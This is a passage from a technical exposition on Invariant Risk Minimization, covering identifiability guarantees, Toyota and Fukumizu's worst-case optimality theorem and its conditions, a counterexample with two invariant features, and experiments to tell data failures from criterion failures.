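Adding environments makes the required division of the values of $z$ more elaborate but does not remove the problem. In this Gaussian model, Lyapunov's theorem on the range of vector measures implies that a suitable division exists for any finite number of environments, with two exceptions. If $z$ is unrelated to the label in one environment, or if one environment exactly reverses the relation in another, no feature computed from $z$ alone can both satisfy the constraint and predict the label. One environment that removes or exactly reverses the spurious relation can therefore help more than many that only vary its strength.

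### Guarantees without linearity

Kamath and colleagues prove a more favourable result for inputs with finitely many possible values. They describe each environment by one or more numbers, such as the colour-flip rate in Colored MNIST, and ask how the data distribution changes with those numbers. If the only restriction is that it changes continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the distribution can follow one pattern over the whole training range and another outside it.

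The situation improves if the distribution is an *analytic* function of those numbers, meaning that its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. If the inputs also take only finitely many values, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify every representation that is invariant across the whole family. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that is not invariant across the family would look invariant in both environments only by coincidence. This result covers the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. For inputs with infinitely many values, the corresponding theorem requires a continuous range of training environments, so it does not contradict the example with $z$. If $z$ were rounded to a fine grid, that shortcut would no longer be exactly invariant, but the difference would be too small to detect in a realistic sample.

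Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that the exact solution minimizes the worst-case risk without assuming a linear or Gaussian model. They divide the inputs into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider every environment in which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same. Their theorem for squared error has four conditions:

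- any continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments;
- the training environments together cover every possible value of $X_1$;
- the representation has more output dimensions than $X_1$;
- the probability density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification, the last condition changes. Every value of $X_1$ must leave at least two labels possible.

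The proof has two main steps. First, for any predictor, there is an environment in which $X_2$ is pure noise, and there the predictor can do no better than the average of $Y$ given $X_1$. Second, the set of environments is so large that a representation invariant across all of them cannot depend on $X_2$. Minimizing training risk over such representations then gives the average of $Y$ given $X_1$.

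The first condition assumes much of what a user would want to know. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that it does not hold in general, and that it is still unknown which conditions on the training environments would ensure it in their setting. The classification condition is also restrictive, since it excludes photographs whose content determines the label. Their definition of invariance is stricter than that of Arjovsky and colleagues because it concerns the whole distribution of the label instead of its average. The running regression example does not meet this definition, because the noise in $Y$ changes with $s$. The theorem shows that minimizing the training risk does no further harm if the training environments reveal exactly the right invariances and the other conditions hold, but those conditions still have to be established.

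### Choosing between two invariant features

Even that conclusion depends on which environments one wants to cover. Kamath and colleagues construct a family in which the training environments identify all the invariances correctly, yet the exact IRM solution has the higher worst-case risk. Neither the scalar head nor the penalty causes this higher risk.

Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone, and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Either feature therefore gives an invariant predictor, but their joint relation to the label changes, so no invariant predictor can use both. A parameter $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3 sets how often $X_2$ is zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the risks are

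$$R(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta .$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, $X_2$ has the lower risk in each of them, and IRM selects it. As $\theta$ approaches 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always zero, and the risk rises to 0.50, the same as for always predicting zero, while $X_1$ would have kept it at 0.47. The difference is small, but the example shows that an invariant relation does not imply an invariant risk.

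The example is compatible with Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem because their set of environments is much larger. It includes every distribution that preserves the relation between $X_1$ and the label. Some of these distributions change the relation between $X_2$ and the label, so $X_2$ could not remain invariant.

### Whether the data or the criterion is at fault

A defender of IRM can reply that most of these failures come from the data. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for diverse environments, and they observe that two were often sufficient in their experiments. The reply is convincing when there is only one environment, when the environments share a spurious relation, or when there are too few of them. In the example with two spurious features, we can't determine from the training data whether the sum of those features or the invariant feature will keep its relation to the label, so a method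 would have to guess or rely on outside knowledge.

The reply is weaker for the example with $\theta$. The risk of $X_2$ differs between the training environments while that of $X_1$ is constant, and IRM does not use this warning sign. The REx penalty on the variance of the risks would favour $X_1$, but it is not a better criterion in general, because in the running regression it favours the variable that $Y$ causes. With the shortcut based on $z$, the data are sufficient for a linear representation but not for an unrestricted one, so the failure comes from the model's flexibility.

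Two kinds of experiment can separate these explanations. The first adds environments in which the suspected relation changes, while keeping the criterion and the model fixed. If the failure disappears, the original data caused it, as in the seven-environment simulation of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The second changes the criterion or the model and keeps the data fixed. If the invariant predictor then scores best for a reason that does not depend on knowing the test environment, the data were sufficient. Either experiment is informative only when the solver comes close to the exact solution, so it is best to start with small problems whose answers are known.

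On a real dataset, the refitting check from the previous section can help diagnose a failure. If the representation fails the check in the training environments, the original problem is still unsolved. If it passes but a new environment needs a different head, the training environments were not diverse enough, and adding the new one should help. If one head is optimal in every environment but another invariant representation has a lower worst-case risk, the criterion selected the wrong representation.
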